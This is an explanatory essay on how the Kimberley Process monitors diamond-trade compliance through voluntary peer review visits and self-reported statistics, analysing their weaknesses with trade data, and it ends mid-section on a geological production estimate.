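# Peer review visits and self-reported statistics as compliance monitoring in the Kimberley Process, and what a certified-compute club would need

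## The Kimberley Process and how it came to have no inspectors

The Kimberley Process (KP) is a body of governments that runs an international certification scheme for rough (uncut) diamonds. Its members, called Participants, are states and regional organisations such as the European Union. The diamond industry and civil society groups take part as observers. Under the scheme, in force since 1 January 2003, Participants trade rough diamonds only with one another, and every shipment across a border carries a government certificate that the stones do not finance rebels. The KP has no inspectorate. Participants certify their own exports and compile their own statistics, and they learn about one another's controls mainly from annual reports and short visits by teams of representatives from other Participants, industry and civil society.

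Conflict diamonds are rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against legitimate governments. The definition excludes diamonds that fund a government's own violence. In the 1990s, UNITA in Angola and the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone both funded themselves partly with diamonds. Ian Smillie, who wrote for the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada, put UNITA's exports at up to $700 million a year in 1996 and 1997, about a tenth of world production. His paper *The Kimberley Process* (2002) also cites a De Beers director's much lower figure of 3.7 per cent for all conflict diamonds in 1999. In *International Trade* (2002), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found estimates ranging from about 3 to 15 per cent of the trade.

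African producer states opened the negotiations in May 2000 in Kimberley, the South African mining town, after campaigners had exposed how diamonds funded armed rebels. The states wanted to cut off the rebels' money and protect the legitimate trade, which brought in more than a third of Botswana's national income. The industry had its own reason to take part, since its reputation was at risk. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Big holes in Kimberley process* (2003), one London newspaper had written that diamonds were "poised to become the new fur".

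### What the certificate does

Ministers established the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002 under a short core document, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, which contains its rules. An exporter brings a parcel of diamonds to the government's designated exporting authority, which validates a KP certificate, and the parcel is shipped in a tamper-resistant container. The importing authority requires the certificate and confirms receipt to the exporting authority, stating the certificate number, the number of parcels, the carat weight, and the importer and exporter. The original certificate must remain accessible for three years.

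Participants also agree to ban shipments to and from non-Participants. This ban makes membership valuable, because a producer outside the scheme loses the lawful market. Such a ban could conflict with world trade law, and in May 2003 the World Trade Organization approved a waiver for states that asked for one. The waiver is described in the KP's report to the UN, which Kumalo (2003) sent with his *Letter dated 9 December 2003 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa*.

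A certificate can only contain information the exporting state had when it closed the parcel. Experts can sometimes identify the source of an unmixed parcel, but this becomes practically impossible once traders mix stones from several places. US customs officials told GAO they could not determine the origin by physical inspection. A certificate's reliability therefore depends almost entirely on what happens before the first export.

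### Controls that each state designs for itself

The Kimberley Process core document leaves each Participant to set up its own "internal controls", a system for keeping conflict diamonds out of its shipments. The same state designs the system, runs it and certifies the result. Many of the measures that would make such a system work appear only in an annex of recommendations, which Participants have to consider only "where appropriate".

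| Stage | What Participants undertake | What the annex only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | A system of internal controls, of the state's own design | Licences for mines and small-scale miners; security standards at mining companies |
| Dealing | Nothing specific | Licences for buyers and sellers; sales records kept for five years |
| Export | KP certificate; tamper-resistant container | A declaration by the exporter that the stones are not conflict diamonds |
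| Import | Demand the certificate; confirm receipt | Opening the parcel and comparing the stones with the certificate |

Even the undertakings use the word "should". The scheme is weakest between the mine or riverbed and the exporting authority, and the negotiators knew it. Industry experts and KP members told GAO that without controls there, conflict diamonds might enter the legal trade. A second gap comes after import, when dealers trade stones under an industry "chain of warranties", a voluntary system of assurances on invoices. When the stones are exported again, a government issues a new certificate based partly on those assurances.

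Entry was also easy, since the scheme is open to any applicant "willing and able" to meet its requirements. Smillie pointed out that Belgium's recorded diamond imports from the United Arab Emirates had grown from $4.2 million in 1998 to $149.5 million in 2001, and that the Emirates could nonetheless join without any test. A committee did later check applicants' paperwork, and the list of Participants it approved in October 2003 included the Emirates.

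### How one objector can stop a decision

Only the member governments, called Participants, make decisions, and they do so by consensus. Observers such as the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, attend the annual Plenary and argue their case there. If the Participants can't reach consensus, the Chair holds consultations, but the core document doesn't provide for a vote afterwards. Changing the document also requires consensus, so any Participant can block a proposal to remove its veto. There are now 60 Participants representing 86 countries, according to *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (IANS, 2026).

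Russia's invasion of Ukraine put the rule under strain. In June 2022 Ukraine proposed widening the definition of conflict diamonds to include government actors, and letting a majority expel a member that infringes another member's sovereignty (Cyprus Mail, *Top producer Russia thwarts move to redefine conflict diamonds*, 2022). Neither proposal was likely to pass. Russia, with support from Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali, had already blocked a Western-backed proposal merely to discuss whether its diamonds were funding the war (Reid, *Conflict Minerals*, 2022). In November 2025 the Plenary in Dubai failed to agree on a new definition or choose a chair for 2026, according to the trade magazine JCK (*Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"*, 2025). The KP's chair blamed a "handful of states" (Rapaport, *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond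 Definition*), but the civil society observers said that vetoes had come from all sides (IDEX Online, *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*).

Checks on members also depend on consensus. The core document allows a "review mission" to a Participant when there are credible indications of significant non-compliance. But the Plenary has to decide on the mission, and the state concerned has to consent to the visit and to its size, membership and terms. Nothing in the text excludes that state from the Plenary's decision, so it can block a mission there or by refusing consent.

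### The argument over monitoring

The negotiators deliberately left the Kimberley Process without inspectors. Monitoring was the longest and angriest dispute in the negotiations. In February 2002 seven campaign groups issued a "report card" saying that no government had spoken for stronger monitoring at the November 2001 meeting (reprinted in IMPACT's *Other Facets*, 2002). They graded monitoring "Fail" and named Russia, China and Israel among the supporters of the weak provisions. A declassified CIA paper, *Russia Increasingly Influential in the Global Diamond Market*, reports that Russia was at the forefront of a successful effort to kill a plan for an international enforcement agency. In Ottawa in March 2002, the negotiators settled on review missions with the consent of the country under review.

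GAO examined that text three months later. Its auditors measured the scheme against five standards for organisations' internal controls, including monitoring, and found that monitoring relied primarily on voluntary participation and self-assessment. No Participant was required to examine any other, so a review could begin only after a complaint, and GAO expected only obvious cases to come up. It warned that the scheme might give the "appearance of control" while conflict diamonds continued to enter the trade.

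The State Department answered that GAO had given too little weight to the political commitments already won, and that nobody could realistically negotiate more controls before the launch. The Treasury thought more controls would raise costs and divert enforcement staff without improving enforcement. State may well have been right about what governments would sign in 2002, but its reply did not address GAO's concern about whether the scheme would work once they had signed.

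Smillie published the fullest alternative that same year. He proposed that three or four experts from the diamond industry, law and law enforcement visit every Participant at least once every two years and that their reports go on the scheme's official website. Any Participant could also request a "challenge" mission to another, to take place within two months. He supported routine visits with figures such as the $128 million of rough diamonds that Belgium recorded from Gambia in 1996, although Gambia has no diamonds.

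Governments gave him three reasons for refusing, and they are not equally good.

Cost is the easiest to test. Smillie suggested a levy of 0.1 per cent on transfers of rough diamonds and estimated that it would raise more than $79 million a year. That looks several times too high. World production in 2000 was worth $7.86 billion by GAO's figures, and exports came to three times that because stones cross borders repeatedly, so a levy collected on every export would have raised roughly $24 million. That would still have easily covered the cost of reviews. In September 2003 *Other Facets*, Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter, assumed a price of $50,000 a review, at which reviewing sixty Participants once every three years costs $1 million a year.

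Commercial secrecy was a more serious worry. In some countries a single company dominates the trade, so a national total reveals that company's business. GAO found that some governments withheld statistics for this reason. Smillie replied that financial auditors routinely see and protect confidential figures, and that reviewers would be examining a government's system of controls and would not need to examine individual firms. This is a good answer for visits but a weaker one for published statistics.

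Another objection concerned sovereignty. One head of delegation argued that no international agreement had compulsory monitoring, so diamonds should not be the first. Smillie cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive verification, and the mandatory aviation security audits that 187 governments had endorsed in March 2002. He also argued that a state which freely joins a club accepts its rules, and that those rules could include inspection. But he conceded that no one can force a mission on a state that refuses it, and his own plan let a Participant turn down a challenge mission, though the refusal would be published. The two sides were closer on compulsion than the rhetoric suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether every Participant should receive routine visits, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

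### Sun City

The scheme started in January 2003 with the question still open. The April Plenary put it off until October. In a statement from Global Witness (2003), campaign groups complained of yet another postponement. A review mission to the Central African Republic in June was somewhat encouraging. The country's new authorities had invited it after a change of government in March, and its members spent eight days there and said they were satisfied with the country's capacity to run the scheme.

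When the Participants met at Sun City, South Africa, on 29 October 2003, the South African chair proposed independent missions to every member every three years. Alliances had shifted since 2001, and the United States, the European Union and Canada now supported peer review. So did the World Diamond Council, whose members had a brand to protect. Australia, China, India and Japan had fiercely opposed mandatory reviews, according to a Financial Times report relayed by JCK, and the Mail & Guardian counted Zimbabwe among the states that lobbied against any monitoring beyond annual reports. According to IRIN's *NGOs Urge Greater Transparency of Diamond Control* (2003), some of the objectors argued that impartial review went beyond what they had agreed to.

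Because decisions required consensus, the proposal was narrowed until the objectors could accept it. Every Participant would file an annual report using a standard questionnaire, and review missions would remain available for serious cases. The proposal now also included the "review visit", a routine visit to any Participant that volunteered for one. The Plenary declared it "desirable for the largest number of Participants possible to volunteer" by 2006, but set no timetable of visits.

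Defenders of the compromise expected it to work because a country under suspicion would want to clear its name, and one that stayed away would lose business. Kim Eling, the KP's head of monitoring, told the Mail & Guardian that voluntary review would show that the process was "inclusive and not out to punish". Judith Sargentini of the Dutch-based campaign Fatal Transactions thought the incentives worked the other way, and that the interesting countries were the ones that did not volunteer. Amnesty International, in *Scheme to End the Trade in Conflict Diamonds*, called the outcome a significant step but regretted that there was still no regular, impartial monitoring of all Participants.

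Countries' first responses to peer review were mixed. Ten volunteered for visits immediately, including the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Republic of Congo, the two under most suspicion. A year later, Japan, China, Thailand, Namibia and the United States had still not set dates for reviewers to visit, according to a November 2004 commentary in the Global Policy Forum archive.

Russia was the hardest test of peer pressure, because the scheme depended on members publishing their diamond data and Russia's were a state secret. Golan (2003) reported in *Russian Parliament Declassifies Gem, Metals Data* that parliament amended the secrecy law in October 2003, but only as far as the KP required. Global Witness complained in *Major Diamond Player in Non-Compliance with Worldwide Agreement* that more than a year later President Putin had not signed the change and Russia had supplied no statistics.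 Russia was due to take the chair in January 2005. JCK reported that it released its figures on 23 December 2004, as a condition of participating in the scheme and leading it. Pressure had worked, but only after almost two years and with the chairmanship at stake.

No attempt at reform has changed the definition of a conflict diamond or the consensus rule. The Plenary in New Delhi, held from 30 November to 4 December 2026, again ended without agreement on the definition. According to a headline in IDEX Online on 6 December, it also closed without a communiqué. The Indian government's statement, as relayed by IANS, is consistent with that headline. It mentions no communiqué and lists four administrative decisions, on the secretariat's funding and budget and on who will lead the KP next.

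## How a review visit is arranged, carried out and reported

The voluntary visits that Participants agreed on at Sun City in 2003 grew into the KP's main check on its members. The Working Group on Monitoring, a committee of governments, industry and campaign groups, oversees the visits. It told the 2006 Plenary in Gaborone, Botswana, that the KP had completed 34 reviews, 15 of them that year, and that 42 Participants had received or invited a visit. The same Plenary revised the rules.

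The 2019 Plenary in New Delhi revised the rules again, adopting a new decision on annual reports, review visits and review missions. Stéphane Fischler, then president of the World Diamond Council, told the Plenary that the KP needed more stringent peer review and had to enforce its own standards more consistently, and he asked for a permanent secretariat (Fischler, 2019). Benson's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process* describes the rules now in force. Benson works in communications for the World Diamond Council, so his account comes from inside the system.

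### Routine visits and special missions

| | Review visit | Review mission |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Routine examination of a Participant's controls | Credible indications of significant non-compliance |
| How it starts | The Participant invites a team | The KP Chair decides, on the monitoring group's recommendation |
| Terms | Standard terms of reference | Terms set for the case, with the state's consent |
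| Timing | At least once every five years | When the need arises |

The way a mission starts seems to have changed. Under the core document, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, the suspect state could block a mission in the Plenary. In Benson's account the Chair now decides, so a mission would no longer have to wait for the annual meeting. The state can still refuse it, because the core document requires "the consent of the Participant concerned".

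Consent is easier to get from a state that needs something from the KP. For example, the KP dropped Lebanon from its list of members in April 2004 because the country's president had still not approved the necessary law. Lebanon was back on the list in 2005, after the law had passed and two review missions had gone there. A state whose diamond trade is running normally has much less reason to let a mission in.

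### From the annual report to the final report

A review begins with the report that each Participant submits by 31 March on the previous year. The monitoring group reads the report alongside the Participant's trade and production statistics, then sends the Plenary a summary of its findings on each Participant.

Not every member files an annual report. In July 2012 the monitoring group noted that all but one had arrived, according to a summary on the Kimberley Process's *Working Group on Monitoring* page. For 2025, the KP received 54 annual reports from a membership of 60, IANS reports. Yet every Participant met its statistical reporting requirements for that year, according to the Indian government statement in Webindia123's *Kimberley Process adopts four key decisions to strengthen global diamond trade governance* (2026). Some members therefore seem to have submitted statistics without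 describing the controls behind them.

Next, the host country invites the visit. The visit still seems to depend on the host asking for it, even though the five-year interval sounds like an obligation. In its closing remarks to the 2025 Plenary, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained that some countries had not requested a visit at all.

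The KP draws the team from a pool of experts whom Participants and Observers nominate every year. Nominees need to know the KP's rules, have technical expertise in a relevant field and have worked on the scheme in a producing or trading country. The leader must have been on earlier visits and should ideally speak the host's official language. A team generally has five members, but may have more if it has to split up for field trips. No government or organisation may send more than two. Smillie (2010), in *Paddles for Kimberley*, says the usual mix is three people from other governments, one from industry and one from civil society.

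The team leader prepares the visit, but the host's "focal point", its national contact for the KP, coordinates it on the ground, because only the host can arrange access to government offices, customs posts and mines. This gives the host a good deal of influence over what the visitors see. The rules limit that influence in one respect, by requiring the programme for a repeat visit to cover the problems that the previous team raised.

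A visit usually takes no more than a working week, though the length depends on the country's size and the distance between its mines and border posts. The team examines the government's systems and doesn't audit companies. For instance, it can ask whether officials license dealers and inspect their records, but it won't check a dealer's books to see whether the stones bought match the stones sold. A country with good procedures could therefore get a fairly favorable review even if its dealers are dishonest.

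After the visit, the leader coordinates the drafting of the report and sends the draft to the KP Chair and the government under review. Once the government has commented, the leader submits a final version to the head of the monitoring group. Team members are supposed to write as professionals, not as representatives of the governments or organisations that sent them, and the report should reflect the opinion of the whole team. This protects the report from looking like one country's attack on another, but having five people agree on the wording may also soften it.

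Under the core document, a mission's report must reach the Chair and the state concerned "within three weeks of completion of the mission". The KP then has another three weeks to post it, with the state's comments, on a members-only part of its website, so other member governments should be able to read the findings within six weeks of the team's departure.

### What visits were like in practice

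Smillie, who wrote his 2010 paper after years inside the KP, thought the system adequate when it worked well. Visits then took about three days and happened about once every three years. For a team of five, that is 15 person-days per visit, or five a year. Under the current rules, five people visit for a working week every five years, which is 25 person-days per visit and also five a year. If both descriptions are right, visits are now longer and less frequent, and each member gets about as much scrutiny as before.

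The KP would have to complete twelve visits a year to keep to a five-year schedule for 60 Participants. The monitoring group finalised six visit reports in 2026, according to IANS. The number of visits that year may have been different, since a team may travel in one year and finish writing in the next, and 2026 may have been unusual. But at six visits a year a full round would take ten years, which fits the Civil Society Coalition's complaint in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit.

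Smillie's worst example of a visit that did take place was the one to Guinea. The KP sent nine people, almost twice the normal team, who spent less than two hours outside the capital and took more than a year to finish their report. Guinea and Lebanon were the two countries whose trade statistics contained anomalies so large that Smillie thought they called for urgent action. Both cases were pending throughout 2009 and still unresolved when he wrote. The team sent to Guinea was clearly big enough, but it hardly went anywhere that could have helped it explain the figures.

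The report on Ghana also took a year, and by then UN investigators had found conflict diamonds passing through the country, which the KP team had missed. In Venezuela the host government ran the whole visit and kept civil society out. Smillie chose these as worst cases rather than typical ones, but they show that the KP could count a visit as complete even when the team had seen little of the diamond trade.

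The work and expense of reviewing were shared unevenly. Some Participants had never sent anyone on a review, several recent teams had no industry member, and some campaign groups were paying more of the costs than most governments. The mining company Rio Tinto Diamonds and the governments of Norway, Switzerland and the United States later contributed to a fund that helped the groups take part. The sums were probably small for a state, but they could decide whether a campaign group joined a team, and the group's representative was often the person most likely to know what was happening in the diamond fields.

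The Civil Society Coalition says that too many visits have become "tick-box" exercises. It also objects that reviewers ignore corruption, environmental damage and the insecurity that feeds illegal trade. The environmental complaint is really about the KP's rules, which reviewers can't change. But a review that ignores corruption can't establish whether certificates are reliable, because a bribed official can put a genuine certificate on smuggled stones.

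### Who can read the reports

All KP members can read a review report, but the public usually can't. The core document asks Participants and Observers to "make every effort to observe strict confidentiality" about compliance matters. Smillie found that the KP sometimes put a summary on its public website. Benson writes that recommendations almost never become public unless the Plenary includes them in its final communiqué.

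Even that outlet has been unavailable lately. The UAE Mission to the UN, speaking for the KP Chair, acknowledged that the 2025 Plenary had adopted no communiqué. The Indian chair, Yashvir Singh, reported the 2026 Plenary's outcomes in a statement, which, unlike a communiqué, does not need every government's agreement.

Benson defends the secrecy. He argues that discussion is frank in private, and that the purpose is to get results and "not simply to name and shame". He thinks it is too simple to regard reviews mainly as investigations, because much of a team's work is to recommend improvements, which is why many governments welcome visits. In most of the difficult cases, he says, a programme based on the reviewers' recommendations eased the problem. Governments weren't always enthusiastic, but they went along because they needed access to the legal market.

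This argument has some merit. A host that expects to read about its failings in the newspapers will be more careful about what it shows visitors, and under a voluntary system it may not invite them. Smillie, who had heard the argument often, replied that insiders already knew most of the failings, so secrecy protected very little. He added that by hiding the recommendations, the KP gave up the pressure that publicity would have put on governments to carry them out, and kept citizens from learning that nobody had followed them up.

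He also pointed to the KP's trade statistics, which members had once insisted on keeping confidential. By 2010 the KP had made much of the data public, without any apparent harm. The comparison is limited, because a government compiles its own statistics, while a critical report contains other people's judgement of that government. Smillie's second answer is stronger. The KP could keep a team's conversations private and still publish the team's recommendations, noting which ones the government had carried out. Unless the KP publishes at least that much, outsiders can't check Benson's claim that most of the difficult cases improved.

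### From a finding to a sanction

The core document contains no list of penalties, and it speaks of "significant non-compliance" without defining it. The KP filled part of this gap in 2008 with guidelines on serious non-compliance, which it revised in 2012. They arrange the possible responses in order of severity:

1. The KP queries the state about the suspected problem.
2. It sends a review mission.
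3. The state follows a compliance programme to correct what the mission found.
4. The KP places the state under enhanced monitoring.
5. As a last resort, it suspends the state's trade in rough diamonds.

The monitoring group handles the evidence, and a separate Committee on Participation and Chairmanship advises the Chair when a member fails to meet the requirements. That advice can lead to the member's removal, according to the Kimberley Process's *KP Governance* page. Governments make the final decision by consensus.

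An orderly sequence of steps gives a government with weak controls time to repair them, and it spares honest miners and dealers a trade ban over something officials could fix in a few months. But it works only if the KP moves to the next step when one fails, and in 2010 Smillie saw little sign of that. Review teams had repeatedly reported extremely weak internal controls in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Sierra Leone, yet little had changed in seven years. When a problem became pressing, the KP tended to offer "technical assistance", but Guyana and Ghana were still waiting for the help it had promised them.

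Two years after the KP adopted its guidelines, Smillie proposed his own phased approach, which would begin with assistance and private pressure, move to public criticism, and end with suspension and expulsion. He wanted independent monitors to carry out the reviews, and a trust fund so that help would arrive on time. *A work in progress* (Benson, 2022) reports that the 2019 Plenary agreed such a fund could be useful but put off the decision, apparently until there was a permanent secretariat to go with it.

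### What the secretariat does

Smillie wanted a small secretariat to manage the reviews and follow up on their recommendations. The KP now has a permanent secretariat, but it doesn't appear to have that job.

From 2013 members of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, ran a support office that helped the KP Chair with logistics and management, as the council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process* explains. Industry representatives also led several of the working groups. In 2022 the Plenary chose Botswana to host a permanent secretariat. The United Arab Emirates inaugurated it in Gaborone in 2024, while holding the chair, according to *Kimberley Process Chair Updates UN General Assembly*, published by DMCC, the Dubai free zone where much of the Emirates' diamond trade takes place.

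The administrative support described in the core document consists of passing messages between members, keeping a collection of their laws and statistics, and preparing documents for meetings. The Plenary can assign further duties, so it could ask the secretariat to track overdue visits or unanswered recommendations without amending the core document. In 2026, though, the monitoring group still finalised the review reports.

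The secretariat has also had trouble covering its costs. At a KP meeting in Mumbai in 2026, members had to deal with what World Diamond Council president Ronnie VanderLinden called a serious funding challenge, according to *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best*, from India's gem and jewellery export council (GJEPC). The New Delhi Plenary that December approved a 2027 budget and a way to fund the secretariat until 2029.

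## What production and trade statistics can and cannot reveal

Review visits are short and infrequent, while statistics reach the KP every three months and cover every Participant, including those that have never invited a review team. The statistics can have serious consequences. In 2004 the KP removed the Republic of Congo after a review of its export figures. But governments compile the figures themselves, and diamonds smuggled with the right paperwork cause no discrepancy in them.

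### What governments report

An annex to the core document, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, sets out the reporting duties. Every quarter, each Participant publishes its imports and exports of rough diamonds by value and by weight in carats (a carat is a fifth of a gram). It also publishes the number of KP certificates it validated for exports and the number of imported shipments that arrived with one. Every six months, producing countries publish how much they mined. All figures are due within two months of the period's end. Trade figures should show, "wherever possible", where the stones originated and which country shipped them, and they use customs codes that separate industrial stones from gem-quality ones.

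Governments don't have to report how many diamonds are in stock in their country or how many carats local factories cut and polish, and both gaps make the production and trade figures harder to test.

Under the annex, each state collects its data by "existing national processes and methodologies". According to Benson's *Revealing the dark side of the moon*, countries counted differently, which made their figures hard to compare, and the Plenary eventually required them all to take trade figures from KP certificates. Production figures cannot be taken from certificates, because a diamond gets its first one only when it leaves the country.

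The Working Group on Statistics collects the data and looks for anomalies. The US Census Bureau has chaired it since 2009, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) reviews what Participants submit. Benson expected the KP's new secretariat to take over the statistics three years after opening, which would be in 2027. A state that habitually fails to report risks suspension or expulsion, but false figures submitted on time are harder to catch because the data are, according to the KP's statistics website, "supplied and verified by Kimberley Process Participants".

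The public gets less detail than the governments do, and gets it later. The Kimberley Process publishes annual statistics in its *Public Statistics Area* about six months after the year ends, and may revise earlier years at the same time. The tables give each country's total trade but not its trade with each partner.

### Three ways to test the figures

| Test | Calculation | What honest, complete figures should give |
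|---|---|---|
| Mirror comparison | Country B's recorded imports from A, minus A's recorded exports to B | Close to zero |
| Material balance | Production + imports − exports − local cutting − growth in stocks | Close to zero |
| Value per carat | Value ÷ weight, compared between imports and exports or between years | Little change, unless prices or the mix of stones changed |

Outsiders can do a mirror comparison only for the world as a whole, where total imports should equal total exports. The Kimberley Process's *Annual Global Summary* for 2024, as first published, lists imports of 287.4 million carats and exports of 284.9 million, a gap of 0.9 per cent. The *Annual Global Summary* (2026) lists imports of 263.6 million carats and exports of 264.1 million for 2025, a gap of 0.2 per cent in the other direction. Participants counted 30,469 certificates for imports that year and 30,583 for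 exports.

Most of a gap this small could come from shipments being recorded on different dates. A parcel that leaves Dubai on 30 December may reach Mumbai in January, so the two governments record it in different years. The quarterly figures for 2025 are consistent with this explanation. Exports exceeded imports by 674,000 carats in the first quarter and fell short of them by 402,000 in the last, as might happen if the number of parcels in transit rose and fell. A gap in the same direction every quarter would be more worrying, because consistently higher exports might mean that parcels were disappearing on the way, and consistently higher imports might mean that some were arriving on forged certificates.

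The values match less well. Participants valued their 2025 imports at $325 million more than their exports, or 1.3 per cent, though the imports weighed slightly less. An importing authority may value a parcel differently from the exporting one, since diamond prices are partly a matter of opinion. Some gaps are surely clerical. South Korea's entry for 2024 lists nearly 42,000 carats of imports but no import certificates, probably because someone left the field blank. If the imports really had no certificates, that would be a flagrant breach of the scheme.

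Large errors can also cancel out, leaving only a small gap between total world exports and imports. If recorded imports fall a million carats short of exports between one pair of countries and exceed them by a million between another pair, the world totals still match. A proper mirror comparison therefore needs figures for each pair of trading partners, and even governments that have them can find it hard to trace the cause of a gap. The US Census Bureau checks its figures against those of its partners, but US law forbids it to discuss individual shipments with them.

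**Material balance.** Angola, which reported no imports in either year, is a good example of why one year's figures can mislead.

| Angola | Mined | Exported | Mined minus exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14.0 million carats at $101 | 10.1 million at $143 | +3.9 million |
| 2025 | 15.2 million carats at $119 | 17.1 million at $97 | −1.9 million |
| Both years | 29.2 million carats at $110 | 27.2 million at $114 | +2.0 million |

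Angola mined 3.9 million carats more than it exported in 2024, and the difference could have gone into stock, to local cutters, or out of the country illegally. In 2025 it exported 1.9 million carats more than it mined, which could mean that foreign stones were entering the country. The two years together look much less suspicious, because the extra exports in 2025 could have come from stock left over from 2024. Watkin's *Angola Diamond Mines Yield $1.8B in Revenue in 2025* reports that Sodiam, the state diamond seller, credited part of its higher 2025 sales to strategies to prevent excess stock. The average values also fit, since Angola seems to have sold its better stones in 2024 and its cheaper ones in 2025. The KP's statistics can't confirm this explanation because they don't include stocks.

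Botswana's figures show how much the balance depends on reported production. The KP first put the country's 2024 output at 28.2 million carats. Adding imports and subtracting exports left 14.2 million carats in the country, half a year's production. The KP later revised output to 18.1 million carats, according to Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year*. That correction, which was larger than the Democratic Republic of Congo's output that year, brings the remainder down to about 4 million carats if the trade figures stayed the same.

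It also changed how people read the next year's data. GJEPC's *Russia Still Leads in Rough Diamond Output, But Botswana’s Value Jumps 45%* interpreted a 70 per cent rise in Botswana's value per carat as a sign of larger or better stones. The rise was only 9 per cent when measured against the figure first published for 2024.

Some countries report production and exports that match exactly. The Kimberley Process's *Global Summary* of production for 2025 lists Tanzania as mining 374,105.26 carats worth $52,907,592.20, and the companion summary of exports lists the same weight and value. Guyana's figures also match exactly. The most likely reason is that officials fill in production from the export papers. They may have no other records for small-scale mining, but this makes comparing production with exports useless as a check, because copied figures will always balance.

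Lesotho reported producing 695,888.15 carats in both 2024 and 2025, though at different values. Two years of mining can't plausibly produce the same weight to the hundredth of a carat, so somebody probably copied one year's figure to the other. The repeated figure matters because Lesotho exported 1.24 million carats in 2024, about 550,000 more than it reported mining.

The biggest unknown is India, where factories cut most of the world's diamonds. India imported 106.1 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025 and exported 15.0 million. The remaining 91.1 million carats were almost as much as the whole world mined that year. Factories probably cut nearly all of them, but without figures from the factories, a discrepancy of a few million carats would go unnoticed.

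Diamond deposits differ in quality, so the value per carat of exports varies widely between countries. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo's exports averaged $7 a carat and Namibia's averaged $283. A sudden change in a country's average can therefore mean that stones from elsewhere have entered its exports.

A change in the average value per carat can also mean very little, especially when the quantities are small. Sierra Leone's exports averaged $134 a carat in the first quarter of 2025 and $2,106 in the third, when the country exported less than 24 carats, so a single valuable stone could have caused the increase. Comparing values per carat is more useful for countries that trade diamonds without mining them, since their exports should resemble their imports. Singapore re-exported exactly the weight it imported in every quarter of 2025, and the value rose by about 3.5 per cent between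 import and re-export, which looks like an ordinary trading margin.

### Why smuggled stones can match perfectly

Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 carats from rebels, carries them across a border and tells officials in the next country that local miners dug them up. The officials add 1,000 carats to national production and issue a certificate for the export. In Antwerp, customs officers open the parcel, find 1,000 carats and record the import.

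The mirror gap is zero, because both governments took the weight from the same certificate. The material balance is zero too, because the falsely reported production cancels out the export. The value per carat might shift a little, but nobody would notice if the country exports hundreds of thousands of similar stones.

The rule that trade figures must come from certificates therefore removed a lot of honest confusion, but it also made matching figures less informative. GAO's *Conflict Diamonds* (2006) reports that the KP's statisticians compared data for 2004 and found that exports and imports matched better when both came from certificates. The United States, which mined no diamonds and did not switch to certificates until early 2006, reported exporting about 3 million carats more than it imported in 2003. Some of the excess came from polished stones and jewellery that shippers had filed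 as rough, and some from a Census method that estimated doubtful weights from past prices. Other corrections had reduced the excess to under 300,000 carats by 2005, before the switch. When both figures come from the same certificate, a match mainly shows that both countries copied it correctly, and this also applies to the close match in the world totals for 2025.

Confirming receipts adds something, because the importing country has to report that a particular parcel arrived. An exporting authority can then spot a parcel that went missing. GAO asked four of America's trading partners how often this happened:

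| Exporter, 2005 | Shipments to the US | Confirmed by the US | Confirmed by all other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1,333 | 18% | 97% |
| United Kingdom | 262 | 50% | 92% |
| Canada | 44 | 16% | 90% |
| Israel | 286 | 14% | Most, but no figures |

The United States received only 4 per cent of Belgium's shipments but accounted for more than half of the unconfirmed ones. The US government had left confirmation to importers and no agency checked that they did it, so it learned of the problem only when foreign authorities complained. After the State Department wrote to about 150 importers in 2006, the confirmation rate for Belgian shipments rose to 35 per cent. The government then promised a new system in which the Department of Homeland Security would list all arrivals every month and the State Department would send the confirmations abroad, according to JCK.

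This failure happened in a rich country that had campaigned for stronger monitoring, and the trade totals alone would not have exposed it. The figures for other countries are more encouraging, since those countries confirmed receiving nearly everything Belgium sent them. But a confirmation shows only that the parcel arrived, not where the stones came from.

Few officials look inside parcels of rough diamonds. GAO found that the main US random inspection programme opened less than 1 per cent of rough diamond imports, and that no US agency opened exports. During two periods in 2004 and 2005, customs officers inspected every rough diamond shipment arriving at New York's JFK airport and found that importers mostly declared their goods correctly.

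### Evidence from outside the KP

The KP's statistics cover trade between its own members, so they can't show a member trading with a country outside the scheme. In October 2007 the campaign group Global Witness looked for this trade in Comtrade, the United Nations database of trade figures, which come mostly from customs departments. *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* covers 29 countries that repeatedly reported diamond trade between 2004 and 2006. It identified $10.2 million of rough diamonds that appeared to have moved between members and non-members, in breach of the KP's central rule. About $8.3 million of this was trade with the Republic of Congo after its removal from the scheme. Among the trading centres, India, the United States and Hong Kong recorded the largest amounts.

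Global Witness acknowledged that some of these entries could be mistakes. A clerk might choose "Republic of Congo" for the Democratic Republic of Congo, or enter "MX", the code for Mexico, for a parcel of mixed origin. In many cases only one of the two countries had recorded the trade. Another possible explanation, which could matter more, is that Comtrade records where goods originated, while the KP records which country shipped them. A Congolese stone that reached Antwerp legally in 2003 and was re-exported to India in 2005 could appear in Comtrade as trade with Congo, even though no member had dealt with that country that year.

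The sum was also tiny compared with world imports of rough diamonds, which were worth $35 billion in 2006 alone. But Comtrade would miss most smuggling, because it contains only what traders declared to customs and fifteen KP members had reported no diamond trade to it. The study makes a stronger case that the KP should make this comparison regularly than that $10.2 million of illegal trade took place.

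Global Witness also found $4.7 million of polished diamonds coming from the Republic of Congo, Uganda and Zambia, none of which were KP members. The KP does not cover polished diamonds, so a factory can turn smuggled rough into goods that need no certificate. Global Witness wanted governments to audit factories' records of rough stones, polished stones and waste. Those audits would also supply the figure for local cutting that is missing from the material balance.

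Geology offers a check on production that doesn't rely on anyone's trade records. French geologists developed a method for the Republic of Congo in 2006, and USGS adapted it for other countries. For small-scale mining the calculation is:

annual capacity = miners × days worked per year × gravel dug per miner per day × carats per unit of gravel

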